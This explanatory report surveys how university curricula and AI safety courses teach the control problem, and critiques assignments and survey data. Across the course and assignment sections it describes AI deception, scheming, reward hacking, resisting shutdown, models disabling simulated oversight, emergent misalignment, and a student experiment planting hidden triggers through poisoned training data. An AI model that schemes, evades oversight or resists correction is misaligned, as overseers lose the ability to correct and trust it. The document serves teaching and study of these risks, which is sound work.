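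The teachers on Daily Nous differed widely over how much attention control deserves. Michal Masny and Adriano Mannino spent the first half of a graduate seminar at Berkeley on alignment and safety. Trystan Goetze, who teaches the ethics of computing at Cornell, listed nine issues that people now raise about AI, including privacy, bias, misinformation and gaps in responsibility, and argued that most are old problems of computing. Control was not on his list, and it would be hard to fit into his argument, because Wiener raised the problem in 1960 but few people then had a machine that could resist correction.

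Law teachers have sometimes put control first. A law casebook on Open Casebook has a chapter titled "Threat 1: Control Problem". Its required readings include an eight-page robotics paper on value alignment, though someone has noted beside the entry that it would be better as a recommended reading. The chapter title at least makes control a subject in its own right, but the word "threat" may lead students to expect an enemy.

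### What CS2023 requires

Curriculum guidelines are meant to set out what every student should learn, whichever textbooks their teachers assign. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society (IEEE-CS) and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) issued the current guidelines for computer science degrees, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), usually called CS2023. CS2023 divides the subject into 17 areas. Within each area, every graduate must know the "CS Core" topics, while "KA Core" topics are recommended for students who go deeper into that area, according to ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024).

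The AI area has 12 of the degree's 270 CS Core hours, or 4.4%. In *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, Eaton and Epstein give 16 hours, or 5.93%, because they include four hours that AI shares with algorithms and mathematics. The previous guidelines, from 2013, required none. Machine learning has four of the 12 hours, and "Applications and Societal Impact" has three.

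ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the chapter that defines the subject area, does not list "alignment" or "safety" as a topic. The nearest required item is "Human autonomy and oversight/regulations/legal requirements". It is the fifth of six points in an overview of AI's effects on society, which shares the three hours with two other topics. If a teacher split the time evenly, oversight, regulation and the law would get ten minutes in total. The same item appears among the KA Core topics on societal impact, and "Human oversight and control" is the last point on an optional list about robotics, after autonomous weapons. The required topics mention biased data, algorithms or evaluation several times.

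The sample learning outcomes cover control even less. One outcome for the unit on societal impact is to analyse an application for problems of "ethics, fairness, bias, trust, and explainability". Another is to describe how generative models fail. No outcome in the chapter involves explaining how people could notice, correct or stop a system that was pursuing the wrong goal.

The required topics include problems that are "underspecified or ill-posed", goal-based and utility-based agents, and the unintended consequences of machine learning. A teacher who already knows the control problem could use any of these to introduce specification gaming, but a teacher who doesn't could cover them all without discussing control.

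The committee that wrote the AI chapter included Peter Norvig, so it probably didn't leave the problem out through ignorance. Eaton and Epstein, who were also members, offer a better explanation. Smaller degree programmes needed a small required core, while larger ones and industry wanted a bigger one. Some reviewers thought the draft neglected classical methods, others that it looked archaic, and others that it had too little ethics. The committee responded to all three complaints. It raised the required time for applications and societal impact from two hours in the March 2023 draft (ACM, 2023) to three in the final version.

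Eaton and Epstein also defend the decision to teach ethics through applications instead of in a separate class. The same language model raises different questions when it writes dialogue for a video game and when it summarises legal texts for a trial. Discussing each case in context lets students see how a technical choice leads to a particular harm. This works well for bias, and it could work for control. Students who build a scheduling agent, for example, can ask who may stop it and how. But some parts of the control problem do not depend on the application. An agent may have much the same reason to avoid shutdown whether it sells coffee or recruits patients, and students who study only separate cases may never learn this general point.

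The document is also from 2023, and to keep courses current, it tells teachers to consider whether newer developments belong in them. The unit on agents, where much of the material on control would fit best, is entirely optional.

### What AI students must take

It is unclear how closely departments follow these guidelines. Eaton and Epstein believe the series heavily influences degree requirements around the world. Muzny and colleagues found no documentation of any university applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum. They could both be right, since a department can borrow a list of topics without adopting the full scheme. For AI students in particular, the requirements that Muzny and colleagues collected in early 2026 are the better evidence.

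Of the 66 AI majors, 25 require an ethics course. Of those 25, 24 also require a general AI course and 21 require machine learning. Students on these degrees have at least two required courses in which control might come up. Students on the other 41 majors may still study plenty of AI, since the average major requires about 18 credits of AI courses, but the requirement ranges from 3 to 42 credits.

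Minors depend even more on a single teacher. Of the 87 minors, 59 name exactly one required course, and four name none. The most common requirement is a general AI course, found in 78.2% of minors. Many of these students will learn about control only if one lecturer gets to a four-page section at the end of a chapter on utility, or to the ethics chapter in the last week of term.

Many departments are now writing requirements for AI majors. Muzny and colleagues had found 62 such majors by the end of January 2026 and 73 by April. Designers of a new degree can include a class on oversight and faulty rewards before the timetable fills up, but they will have to think of it themselves because CS2023 does not include one.

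## Courses devoted to AI safety and alignment

Students whose degrees don't cover AI control can sometimes take an elective that is mainly about AI safety or alignment. Few universities offered one before 2023, but such courses now exist across North America and in several Asian countries. They go much deeper than the textbook passages, though most don't devote a class to how to shut an AI system down.

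### From one lecture to a whole course

In autumn 2022, alignment was the subject of a single lecture in a Princeton course. The lecturer traced it to worries about an AI takeover, then suggested that misalignment was already doing harm, citing an internal Facebook report from 2018. The report found that 64% of the people who joined extremist groups on the site did so because its algorithms had steered them there. People who wanted more than a lecture had to look outside the university, and hundreds had used AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo.

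In winter 2024, Roger Grosse taught a course called "AI Alignment" at the University of Toronto. As far as he knew, it was the fifth regular course on the subject at a major university, and three of the other four had started within the previous six months.

Two of the four predecessors are fairly easy to identify. Elad Hazan's *Teaching* page lists a Princeton seminar, "AI Safety & Alignment", from autumn 2023. Daniel Brown's University of Utah course, *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, first met on Monday 21 August, which matches the 2023 calendar. A philosophy course at Queens College in New York also began that August, though Grosse may not have known about it. It is unclear which course he meant by the older one.

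By 2025, someone planning a new course had more existing ones to draw on. In *Call for suggestions*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist planning a course at Harvard, asked readers of an online forum for help. The discussion turned up Hazan's and Grosse's courses, one by Max Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford, and a newer one by Peter Henderson at Princeton.

### What fills the weeks

Grosse gave his students a reason to study alignment separately from other AI harms. He argued that most harm from AI so far came directly from what people had designed it to do. For example, a company creates privacy risks when it analyses millions of customers' data. A more general system, able to act without oversight, might cause harm in areas its designers never thought to check. His Monday sessions at the University of Toronto (2024) began with idealised models, such as a perfect planner. Real systems differ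 from these models, but students could work out precisely how the models would behave, then change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still held. Language models took up roughly the second half of the term.

Most of the computing courses that followed spend more time on existing systems. CS120, Lamparth's introduction to AI safety for Stanford undergraduates, is a broad survey of this kind. In autumn 2025, its second week covered rewards and human preferences. Later classes covered data, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), interpretability, evaluation and scalable oversight (supervising a system whose work people cannot fully check). The schedule lists 18 classes, six of them taught by guests (Stanford, 2025). The course also covers fairness, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini would want.

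The schedule changes from year to year, and the changes don't always help students who have misconceptions about control. The 2024 schedule (Stanford, 2024) had a class on the problems with anthropomorphising AI (treating it as if it were human), another on whether an intelligent system wants anything, and a guest lecture on technical governance. In 2025, there was no class on anthropomorphism, the class on what intelligence wants was an optional recording, and governance and evaluation were combined in one class.

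Henderson's 2025 Princeton seminar, *COS 598A*, covered choosing objectives, resisting attacks, checking and monitoring systems, and finally governance. The alignment week's readings covered specification gaming and agents that learn the wrong goal from a sound reward, as the coin-collecting agent did. Researchers call a badly chosen objective a failure of "outer" alignment and a wrongly learned goal a failure of "inner" alignment. In one of the readings, Rohin Shah warns that attempts to sort failures this way are often confused, so students are not the only ones who struggle with the distinction. A later week on "monitoring and control" dealt largely with control in the engineer's sense, such as filters that keep an autonomous machine from taking unsafe actions.

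At Harvard, Barak wanted 80% of his course to be technical. His *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) announced two themes. One was measurement, because AI researchers have repeatedly improved whatever they could measure. The other was scale, with students asking whether each danger and safeguard would get better or worse as systems grew. The 13 lectures of Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) covered topics including how developers train language models, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), AI that speeds up AI research, interpretability and military uses. One lecture dealt with reward hacking (specification gaming by a system that learns from rewards) and scheming (a model hiding its real aims from its developers). A month into the term, Barak's *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) described the course as a "tasting menu" and admitted that many of the topics deserved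 their own course.

The Queens College course assumed no knowledge of AI and little philosophy. Its teacher, who published the plan as *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, spent one week on goal-directed behaviour and another on instrumental rationality and the orthogonality thesis. Students read Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" and Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will", two of the papers that made instrumental convergence famous. The course gave technical alignment one week and one paper. Both readings on orthogonality argue for it. A commenter suggested adding Thorstad's criticism of the singularity hypothesis to a later week, which would have helped students see that parts of the subject are contested.

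*A template syllabus*, a free 16-week plan for law teachers, opens with the catastrophes AI might cause if norms and laws fail to keep up, then covers particular threats and the legal tools for reducing them. The law casebook with the chapter "Threat 1: Control Problem" seems to follow the same plan. Students taught this way should be able to work out who could order a company to shut a system down, and on what legal basis, but may not learn why the system might interfere with the shutdown.

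### Asia and the courses of 2026

Yaodong Yang and Yixin Zhu teach "Large Language Models and Alignment" at Peking University in the autumn, and Tsinghua University also lists the course. Zhu's *Teaching* says it covers the theory, algorithms and hardware of language models, so alignment may be a smaller part than the title suggests. Shen's course at NYU Shanghai, described in *Human-AI Alignment* (2025), opened with what alignment is and what happens without it.

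The Beijing Institute of Mathematical Sciences and Applications ran five lectures on the safety of language models in April 2025. The detailed outline in *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025) ends with alignment, but the list of lectures above it gives the topic of the last lecture as alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for such models, so it is unclear whether students were taught anything about alignment.

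In India, IIT Kharagpur's *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) lists 17 topics, from the basics of transformers to watermarks for AI output. They include scalable oversight but not shutdown or governance, even though the instructors' description of AI safety includes developing norms and policies.

Several North American courses ran in 2026, including UCSB's *AI ALIGNMENT* (2026), a winter course in computing. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026), taught by Scott Niekum, had 24 classes before the project presentations. Many covered how a machine can learn an objective from human behaviour or preferences, and one covered cooperation and corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown.

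This autumn the mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich has been teaching "Mathematics for AI Safety" in Toronto, with up to 60 places. Its tenth week, according to the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026), covers instrumental goals, power-seeking and corrigibility. Liokumovich recommends Hendrycks's textbook and the lecture notes of Grosse, Barak and Lionel Levine of Cornell. Grosse had no such materials to draw on in 2024, when many of the field's basic ideas were scattered across the internet.

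### Shutdown, goals and governance

Going by their schedules and topic lists, these courses divide their time on control very unevenly.

| Course | Shutdown or corrigibility | Goals of AI agents | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queens College, 2023 | No class | Two weeks | One week |
| Princeton, spring 2025 | No class | Part of one week | Two weeks, one of them on economics |
| Stanford CS120, 2025 | No class | One optional class | Half a class |
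| Harvard, autumn 2025 | No class | One week, on scheming and reward hacking | Parts of a few weeks |
| UMass Amherst, spring 2026 | One class, shared with cooperation | Two classes, on reward hacking and deception | No class |
| Fields Institute, autumn 2026 | Part of one week | Part of the same week | No class |

Courses schedule corrigibility as its own topic much less often than jailbreaks or interpretability, though teachers may well discuss shutdown under another heading. A class on scalable oversight could cover it, and Princeton's reading list includes a paper on machines that are uncertain about what people want, which is the idea behind the off-switch game.

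An exception is Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, a separate course for a technical audience. Its description includes, early on, a question a sceptical newcomer would ask: if the AI misbehaved, "wouldn't the operator just modify it or shut it down?" Students study rewards formally and draw on the 2017 paper that introduced the off-switch game. The teachers exclude bias, malicious use, governance and the alignment of current systems. Leaving out current systems, like Müller's narrow definition, could make control look like a problem only with superintelligence.

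Barak published 19 questions that his course might consider, and none is about how to stop or correct a running system. His preference for experiments may be part of the reason. When he asked for suggestions, one reader recommended theoretical work on how a weaker agent can reason about a stronger one. Barak replied that such questions were close to his research background, but he planned to keep the course "very empirical". Another reader wanted students to learn about obstructions, meaning problems that defeat whole families of solutions. For example, if people get only one chance to make a fully superhuman AI safe, no method can rely on watching such an AI misbehave first.

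The case for Barak's choice is that a term is short and nobody can yet test theories about systems that do not exist. That is a weaker reason for leaving out shutdown, because Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight, and students can critique these like any other experiments. Harvard's guests on scheming may have critiqued them.

Computing courses mostly discuss agents' goals as a failure of training, while philosophers begin with what it means to have a goal. Stanford's *How to make a moral agent*, a neighbouring course on minds and values, opens with what it means to have a value and whether people have already built agents. Students with purely technical training could learn to measure reward hacking without asking in what sense the system wants anything, and several common confusions start there.

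The most mathematical courses leave out governance, and CS120 covers it only briefly. Leaving it out is defensible in a mathematics course, but in the earlier sales office example, the company's own rules determined who checked the books and who could suspend the agent.

### A seven-week course in Japan

In *Beyond Prompting*, a paper for AAAI 2026, Phan Xuan Tan, Eiji Kamioka and Van Nguyen compare safety courses in Japan and elsewhere, then evaluate one that they developed. Their survey, which they call illustrative rather than exhaustive, covers six international offerings and three Japanese ones. They judged how much structured technical practice each gave students, such as attacking a model or auditing it for bias. They rated courses at Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon "yes" and the three Japanese entries "limited", with some variation within one of the Japanese entries. Tan and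 colleagues conclude that Japanese courses lean towards ethics and AI literacy, despite a strong push from the government, which launched an AI Safety Institute in 2024.

They may be right, but the comparison is not quite fair. The University of Tokyo's entry is a short course on AI and social justice, where students wouldn't be expected to spend their time breaking models. The nearest American equivalent, MIT's ethics teaching for engineers, was also rated "limited". So was Princeton's seminar, even though Tan and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that its students replicate technical safety papers. The six international entries include no European university, so the survey doesn't show what is taught in Europe.

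Their own course, at a private science and engineering university, was meant to fill the gap. In 2024 it had 35 students, mainly from master's and doctoral programmes, and condensed a 14-week term into seven Wednesday mornings of three and a half hours each. Students worked in seven groups. They did no programming because their technical backgrounds varied, though many had used AI tools.

The first two weeks covered machine learning and simple generative models. In week three, a guest explained how to build a transformer, and the class got an overview of alignment. In week four, students gave presentations and a guest spoke about corrigibility and "agent foundations", the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. Weeks five and six covered outer and inner alignment, oversight, evaluation and governance, and the groups presented their projects in week seven. The seven-week plan listed corrigibility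 as a topic, which Stanford's CS120 and Harvard's course did not.

At the end of the course, the university sent every student an anonymous questionnaire, and 19 replied. Sixteen of them (84%) were satisfied with the course. The share of all students who were satisfied would be 46% if none of the 16 who did not reply were satisfied, and 91% if all of them were.

Students rated what they had achieved in machine learning, knowledge of applications, and reasoning about ethics and safety. The ratings were oddly uniform, with 16 students choosing one of the two highest answers on each question, one choosing neutral and two choosing the lowest. They may have learned equally well in all three areas, or they may have answered based on their overall feeling about the course. No question covered shutdown or the goals of agents.

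Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a voluntary survey may over-represent satisfied students, that they did not test students before and after the course, and that they cannot attribute any gains to it. They still call their sequence of topics "effective", a claim that 19 self-ratings cannot support. The students' written comments are more useful to other teachers. Some students wanted to see code, some thought there were too many guest lectures, and several wanted more time for discussion. One group's project later became a workshop paper at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

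### Harvard's first year

At Harvard, 274 people filled in a form to express interest in Barak's course. He capped enrollment and used a preliminary homework assignment to help choose among the applicants, and the class ended up with 65 students.

In Harvard's (2025) official evaluation, 35 students gave the course an average overall rating of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department, and 23 of them rated it "excellent". Feedback on students' work scored lowest, at 3.59, slightly below the department's average. Several students complained of late changes to readings or requirements, and several wanted more technical depth.

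Another student objected that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel", although much of that work was speculative and full of problems. This student wanted more argument among the whole class and more encouragement to question the guests, and thought that putting nearly every meeting on YouTube would keep discussion tame. (Barak had offered to leave out external speakers who did not want to be recorded, but made no such offer to students.)

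Most classmates seem to have disagreed. Of the 29 who answered, 27 felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics, and 29 of 31 thought most students listened with an open mind. The complaint could still be right, because students can feel comfortable in a class that seldom gives them anything to argue about. In a second, informal questionnaire with 21 replies, students again asked for more time to question the speakers.

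Students answered a question on the evaluation form about whether the course had changed their views. One now considered AI safety the world's most important problem. Another took some risks of misalignment more seriously but still expected AI to be a normal technology in the near future. A third wrote that AI will hold only as much power as people are willing to give it. That answer is too short to show whether the student was expressing a hope about policy or the mistaken belief that people are bound to keep the final say.

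### The dispute over industry influence

Barak divides his time between Harvard and OpenAI, where he works on alignment. The course website disclosed this as a potential conflict of interest and told students whom to contact if they had concerns. Barak said he would consider it a great success if graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. In September 2025 he wrote that he was trying to offer more than an OpenAI perspective but found it challenging, because he could get OpenAI speakers more easily and knew the company's methods best. He was not yet sure how well he was doing.

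Aaron Scher, one of the readers, was surprised, and pointed out that many AI safety programmes attract speakers from across the field and that cold emails often work. Barak replied that seven lecturers from outside OpenAI were confirmed. He explained that his colleagues were more likely to accept his invitations, and that he knew which of them would suit the course. He also wanted each lecture to build on earlier ones, which visitors giving "canned talks" would not do.

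The list addresses Scher's worry about OpenAI better than it addresses the student's complaint about industry, because four of the seven people on it worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Eight of the ten guest lecturers named on Harvard's schedule came from those two companies or OpenAI. The other two came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which study the risks of AI models. The actual mix of speakers may have been somewhat more balanced, since one student praised talks by scholars from other disciplines.

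A speaker's employer matters most when it has an interest in what the speaker concludes. An Anthropic researcher explaining how jailbreaks work has little reason to distort the facts. But OpenAI's chief economist gave the lecture on AI's effects on jobs and inequality, and even if he was fair, students also needed to hear from a labour economist with no stake in the company.

Staff from AI companies also teach and speak at other universities. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists Grosse as a member of Anthropic's alignment team. Two OpenAI employees taught the CS120 class on AI and mental health. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spoke at Princeton, Harvard and Stanford in 2025, and Barak gave a talk at Princeton on a safety method used in OpenAI's models. The companies train the most capable models and publish only part of what they know, so a course without their staff would lose a good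 deal. Harvard's students often named the guests as the best part of the course.

Some critics outside the class feared, more specifically, that a course so close to OpenAI would dwell on short-term harms that embarrass companies and dismiss self-improving AI. The schedule is evidence against this, since it included a whole lecture on self-improvement, with required reading on "intelligence explosions". A more moderate view was that a teacher may work for such a company if he makes clear to students that many reasonable people consider what these companies do highly irresponsible.

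People who want more students to work in AI safety also have an interest in what these courses teach. The compilers of the law template want more young professionals to enter the field, and the Queens College teacher hoped that some students would make it their career. A grantmaker has offered to help with the administrative costs of universities that want to copy Harvard's seminar. Students who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous could reasonably be as wary of recruitment as of OpenAI. Henderson's format at Princeton, which assigned two students to argue against each paper up for debate, is a simple protection against both.

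## What students are asked to do in assignments

Assignments make students use ideas such as specification gaming, so teachers have some chance of seeing misunderstandings that can go unnoticed in a lecture. Assignments can also give students new misconceptions. Both can happen in four kinds of task: a game with a written reflection, the replication of an experiment, a debate over a paper, and a plan for testing a risk. AI tools can now do much of the work in each.

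### A game about paperclips

*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes an introductory AI course that 46 students took at the University of Washington Bothell in spring 2026. The students began by playing Universal Paperclips, a browser game by Frank Lantz in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. They recorded their milestones in a shared spreadsheet and wrote two to three pages in answer to five prompts. The first three covered instrumental convergence, the orthogonality thesis, and value alignment with specification gaming. The fourth covered the limits of human oversight and the "treachery turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and later turns on its overseers. The fifth asked whether an agent that perfectly fulfils its goal can be evil, or whether its designers are responsible.

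The game starts with a button that makes one paperclip per click. The player sells the clips and buys machines that make more. Whenever growth stalls, she has to spend money, materials or computing time on a breakthrough. Her human supervisors award "trust" points, which let her add processors and memory, and she can earn more by curing cancer. She eventually spends 100 points on releasing hypnotic drones, after which people have no control over what she does. The game ends when she has turned all the matter in the universe into paperclips.

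In an assignment where students play an AI that makes paperclips, they use up the Earth without hating anyone. This counters the misconception that a dangerous AI must hate people. Students also buy processors as a means of making more clips, which is a fair example of an instrumental subgoal.

Universal Paperclips assumes much of what its players might think it demonstrates. Frank Lantz, its designer, made paperclips the measure of success, and the player supplies the desire to make more of them. Nobody trains the AI, so students don't see how a system might come to have such a goal, or one its developers didn't intend. Oversight fails because Lantz wrote supervisors who never switch the machine off. The game illustrates the orthogonality thesis only in the sense that an intelligent player can pursue a trivial goal. Instrumental convergence is a claim about many different goals, but the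 game has only one. A teacher could address this by asking which of the same purchases an AI built to cure cancer would also have made.

Late in the game, some of the player's self-copying space probes stop serving her goal and fight her. This is closer to an alignment failure than anything earlier in the game, because she built the probes but could not guarantee what they would pursue. Students who stop playing early will miss it.

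Because the prompts name the concepts that students should find, the essays may also make students' understanding look better than it is. Similarly, another of Pisan's exercises, written by Google's Gemini, asked groups to draft a "Student Bill of AI Rights" and gave three sample rights to show the format, and the groups settled on those three.

Pisan writes that he makes "no causal or learning-outcome claims" in his report. His observations come from course evaluations and from AI-written summaries of three ethics exercises, not from the paperclip essays, so they don't show whether students understood orthogonality any better after the game.

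He is just as careful about syllabi. His course listed Russell and Norvig's textbook but was not based on it, and he points out that a listed text "is not evidence that it shaped the course". The same is true of listed assignments. His 2026 syllabus set aside weeks five to eight for building a language model from scratch, but the class spent that time on team projects, and only an optional reading remained. For students who think programmers write a model's goals line by line, that exercise might have done more than the game, because they would have seen behaviour come from data.

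### Repeating an experiment

Students who wanted a place in Harvard's AI safety course had to submit a "homework zero" a month before the first lecture. The assignment was to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. The course offered students up to $40 for computing costs, according to the *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*.

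Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as they expected. They also asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of these answers were misaligned, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

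Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Because the flawed code was the same whether or not the user had asked for it, Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the answers.

Harvard's version followed later work by Edward Turner and colleagues, who produced the effect in models small enough for a student's budget, using material such as risky financial advice. Three students on the course, Chooi, Siwek and Wang, summarise that work. In outline, students train a small model on bad advice, ask it about other topics, and have a second model score the answers for harm and coherence.

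This exercise is useful for students who believe that an AI does only what its programmers wrote, because the model praises enslavement even though nobody wrote an instruction to do so. It can also lead students to conclude that the model "wants" to rule the world, but Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. They add that their tests may not predict whether a model could do harm in practice.

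Students can also overgeneralize from a few alarming answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Model*, bigsnarfdude published a small model trained for this homework on about 7,000 samples of bad medical advice, and described the effect as misalignment "across ALL domains". The examples were one answer each on medicine, investing and careers. Medicine was the training subject, and the careers answer ("There's no need for a personal preference or advice from others") is more nonsensical than malicious.

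Later research gives students more reasons to be careful. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two models showed it in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The effect appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new coding skill. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a smaller model that stopping early would not be a simple fix. Findings on model size also conflict. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility in eight open models.

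*Position* (2026) reports that 5.88% of a model's coherent answers counted as misaligned after it was trained on harmless aesthetic preferences. An earlier study got a slightly lower rate, 4.01%, from training on deliberately misaligned code. A student whose model gives 5% bad answers after training on bad medical advice therefore can't conclude that the advice caused them until she has trained another copy on good advice for comparison.

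Even that comparison can mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found at first that training on about 40 examples of safe financial advice realigned a misaligned model, which then stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. They later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

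The judge model that scores the answers makes mistakes too. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a case where a model trained on fiction answered serious questions in the style of a story, and the judge marked the answers as misaligned.

Students learn most from replication when they have to deal with problems like these. For Harvard's midterm assignment, they had to reproduce one of five papers and then change something, such as the prompts or the model. One group was unsure how closely its results had to match the original, according to Harvard's course evaluation. Instructors should specify this in the instructions, because a student who thinks she will lose marks for a failed replication has a reason to hide it.

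In the first week, a student named Valerio Pepe presented an experiment testing whether good behaviour would spread in a model as bad behaviour had in the homework. Chooi and colleagues report that when he trained a small model on careful answers about bioethics, its alignment score on environmental policy rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100, which suggested that it did. But when he trained the model on its own answers to ordinary requests, its score on a different set of questions rose more, from 76.6 to 87.85. The two gains are not strictly comparable because the questions and judges differed, but the second makes it doubtful that the ethical content of the training had much to do with the first.

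For a project in Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025), students trained 175 models with different shares of poisoned data to find out how much it takes to plant a hidden trigger. Near the threshold of about 3.6%, identical data planted the trigger in some runs but not in others, so a student who trained only one model could get either result. In their Stanford class project, *Reversing Emergent Misalignment Using Simple Self-Distillation*, Banks and Huang listed relying on a single training run as a limitation, along with possible bias in the judge and the use of only one base model.

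### Arguing over a paper

Debates counted for 35% of the grade in Princeton's seminar. A presenter summarised a paper in at most eight minutes. Two proponents then defended it, like reviewers arguing for a conference to accept it, and two critics attacked it. The critics had to be precise and say which experiment was missing, not just call the experiments unconvincing. The proponents replied, and then the whole class joined in. The audience scored the paper from 1 to 10 both before and after the debate.

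The debate format gives students practice in telling a contested view from an error. In a debate on emergent misalignment, for example, critics could point out that the original eight questions were chosen because they drew interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate of misaligned answers was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, compared with 20% on the original eight. Proponents could reply that the comparison with models trained on secure code still holds. A student who attacks the paper because she thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, or defends it because she thinks one is likely, is using a forecast in place of evidence, an error her opponents have good reason to point out.

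Giving each side two seats can make any paper look evenly contested, even when one side has a definition wrong. The audience's scores do not solve this, because they measure persuasion. A confident critic who thinks misalignment means malice might lower a paper's score, and the teacher would have to correct the mistake afterwards. Princeton also asked for at least four written responses to readings and graded them on effort, not correctness. That probably encourages students to take risks, but a response that contains a misconception can still earn full marks.

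### Planning a test for a risk

The same seminar required a three- to four-page project proposal. Students had to state a hypothesis, name their data, models and measurements, and describe the obstacles they expected. A teacher could set the same task on a single risk without paying for any computing.

Suppose a student wants to know whether the sales agent from the earlier example is more likely to record phantom orders when its target is out of reach. She has to define a phantom order and explain how she will find one. Planning to "see whether the AI gets desperate" isn't enough, because a customer database can't show desperation. She also needs runs with an achievable target for comparison, and she should write down in advance which result would prove her wrong. Having to name something observable helps students avoid treating an AI as a person. The task can also expose confusion between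 bias and control. For example, a student might propose comparing the discounts offered to customers with different surnames, which is a sensible way to test for bias but doesn't address control.

Students who only write a plan don't see anything go wrong, as they would in a replication. A student won't find out that her judge model misclassifies fiction as malice. She may also come to think that passing the test would make the agent safe. But if she saw no phantom orders in 50 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the usual 95% standard. That limit applies only to the simulated office, which may not resemble a real one. A teacher can ask students to calculate the limit as part of the plan.

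### When AI tools can do the homework

Pisan's students could paste an assignment into a chatbot and get an answer in seconds, including any reflections. His 2023 syllabus did not mention AI tools. By 2026 he expected students to use them in all their work but required reflections to be in their own voice. He reasons that a model can imitate a first-person account but cannot honestly supply one, which is true, though someone marking the essay may not be able to tell the difference. A chatbot can probably connect a famous game with famous concepts easily, so a good essay on Universal Paperclips is now weak evidence that its author understands them. Students' answers to questions in class about their own rows in the spreadsheet would be better evidence.

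Replicating a result used to show that a student could program, but a coding agent can now rerun an existing code base. Partly for this reason, Harvard's staff asked students to extend each result they replicated. Harvard also encouraged the use of AI tools and expected more ambitious projects in return. Marks then depend more on whether students chose a good comparison and noticed when a result looked wrong, provided they didn't leave those decisions to the agent too.

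In a debate, a chatbot can draft the opening criticisms, but the student still has to answer the other side in person, so the live exchange is the part worth grading. Written plans are easier to hand off to a chatbot, because chatbots write fluent ones. A teacher would learn more from spending five minutes asking a student why she chose a particular comparison than from reading her plan.

Pisan's students took a similar view. He had removed exams from his course, but when he asked groups to design fair grading for a course like it, most brought exams back. Among the groups whose weightings he had on record, all but one included a supervised, handwritten, oral or quiz-based test, and four gave such tests about 60 to 70% of the grade. He calls this the strongest internal challenge to his design.

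Teachers use these tools too, and one student complained that Pisan's reliance on AI made it harder not to rely on it for assignments. Gemini wrote exercises for him that cited three outside sources. When he checked them, he found that one citation misreported a real paper and another credited a state agency with a framework it had never published. He could not find the third source at all. A wrong definition of the orthogonality thesis could get into an exercise in the same way, and the whole class would then learn it from their teacher.

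## How common the misconceptions are

Nobody seems to have measured how many university students hold the main misconceptions about the control problem. The closest figures come from Field's survey of AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, who should know more about the problem than most undergraduates. The most detailed evidence on students is one instructor's account of what his classes said in 2026. There is much more research on misconceptions about AI in general, but little of it covers control.

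### What AI researchers and engineers believe

Field looked for people with at least a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or at least one peer-reviewed paper. Besides the conference authors and safety fellows, he contacted about 100 doctoral students and about 20 people he knew through LinkedIn. The response rate was 10%, and he suspects that people already interested in AI safety were more likely to reply. If so, his figures understate how common sceptical beliefs are in the field.

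To write the statements, he had the language model Claude extract objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, then reworded the nine most common. The table uses the strict test to sort these statements into misconceptions and contested views.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Kind of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Contested |
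| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | Contested |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | Contested |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | Contested |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | Contested |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | Misconception if it means AI cannot act towards goals; contested if it is about desires |
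| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Misconception if it means every AI |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | Contested |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | Contested |

Only two of the nine can be misconceptions, and each only on one reading, so the 35% and 37% are upper limits on how many people in this sample were mistaken. The belief that AGI is far away is a forecast. Events since 2025 may have made it look less likely, but a forecast can turn out wrong without having been a misconception when someone made it.

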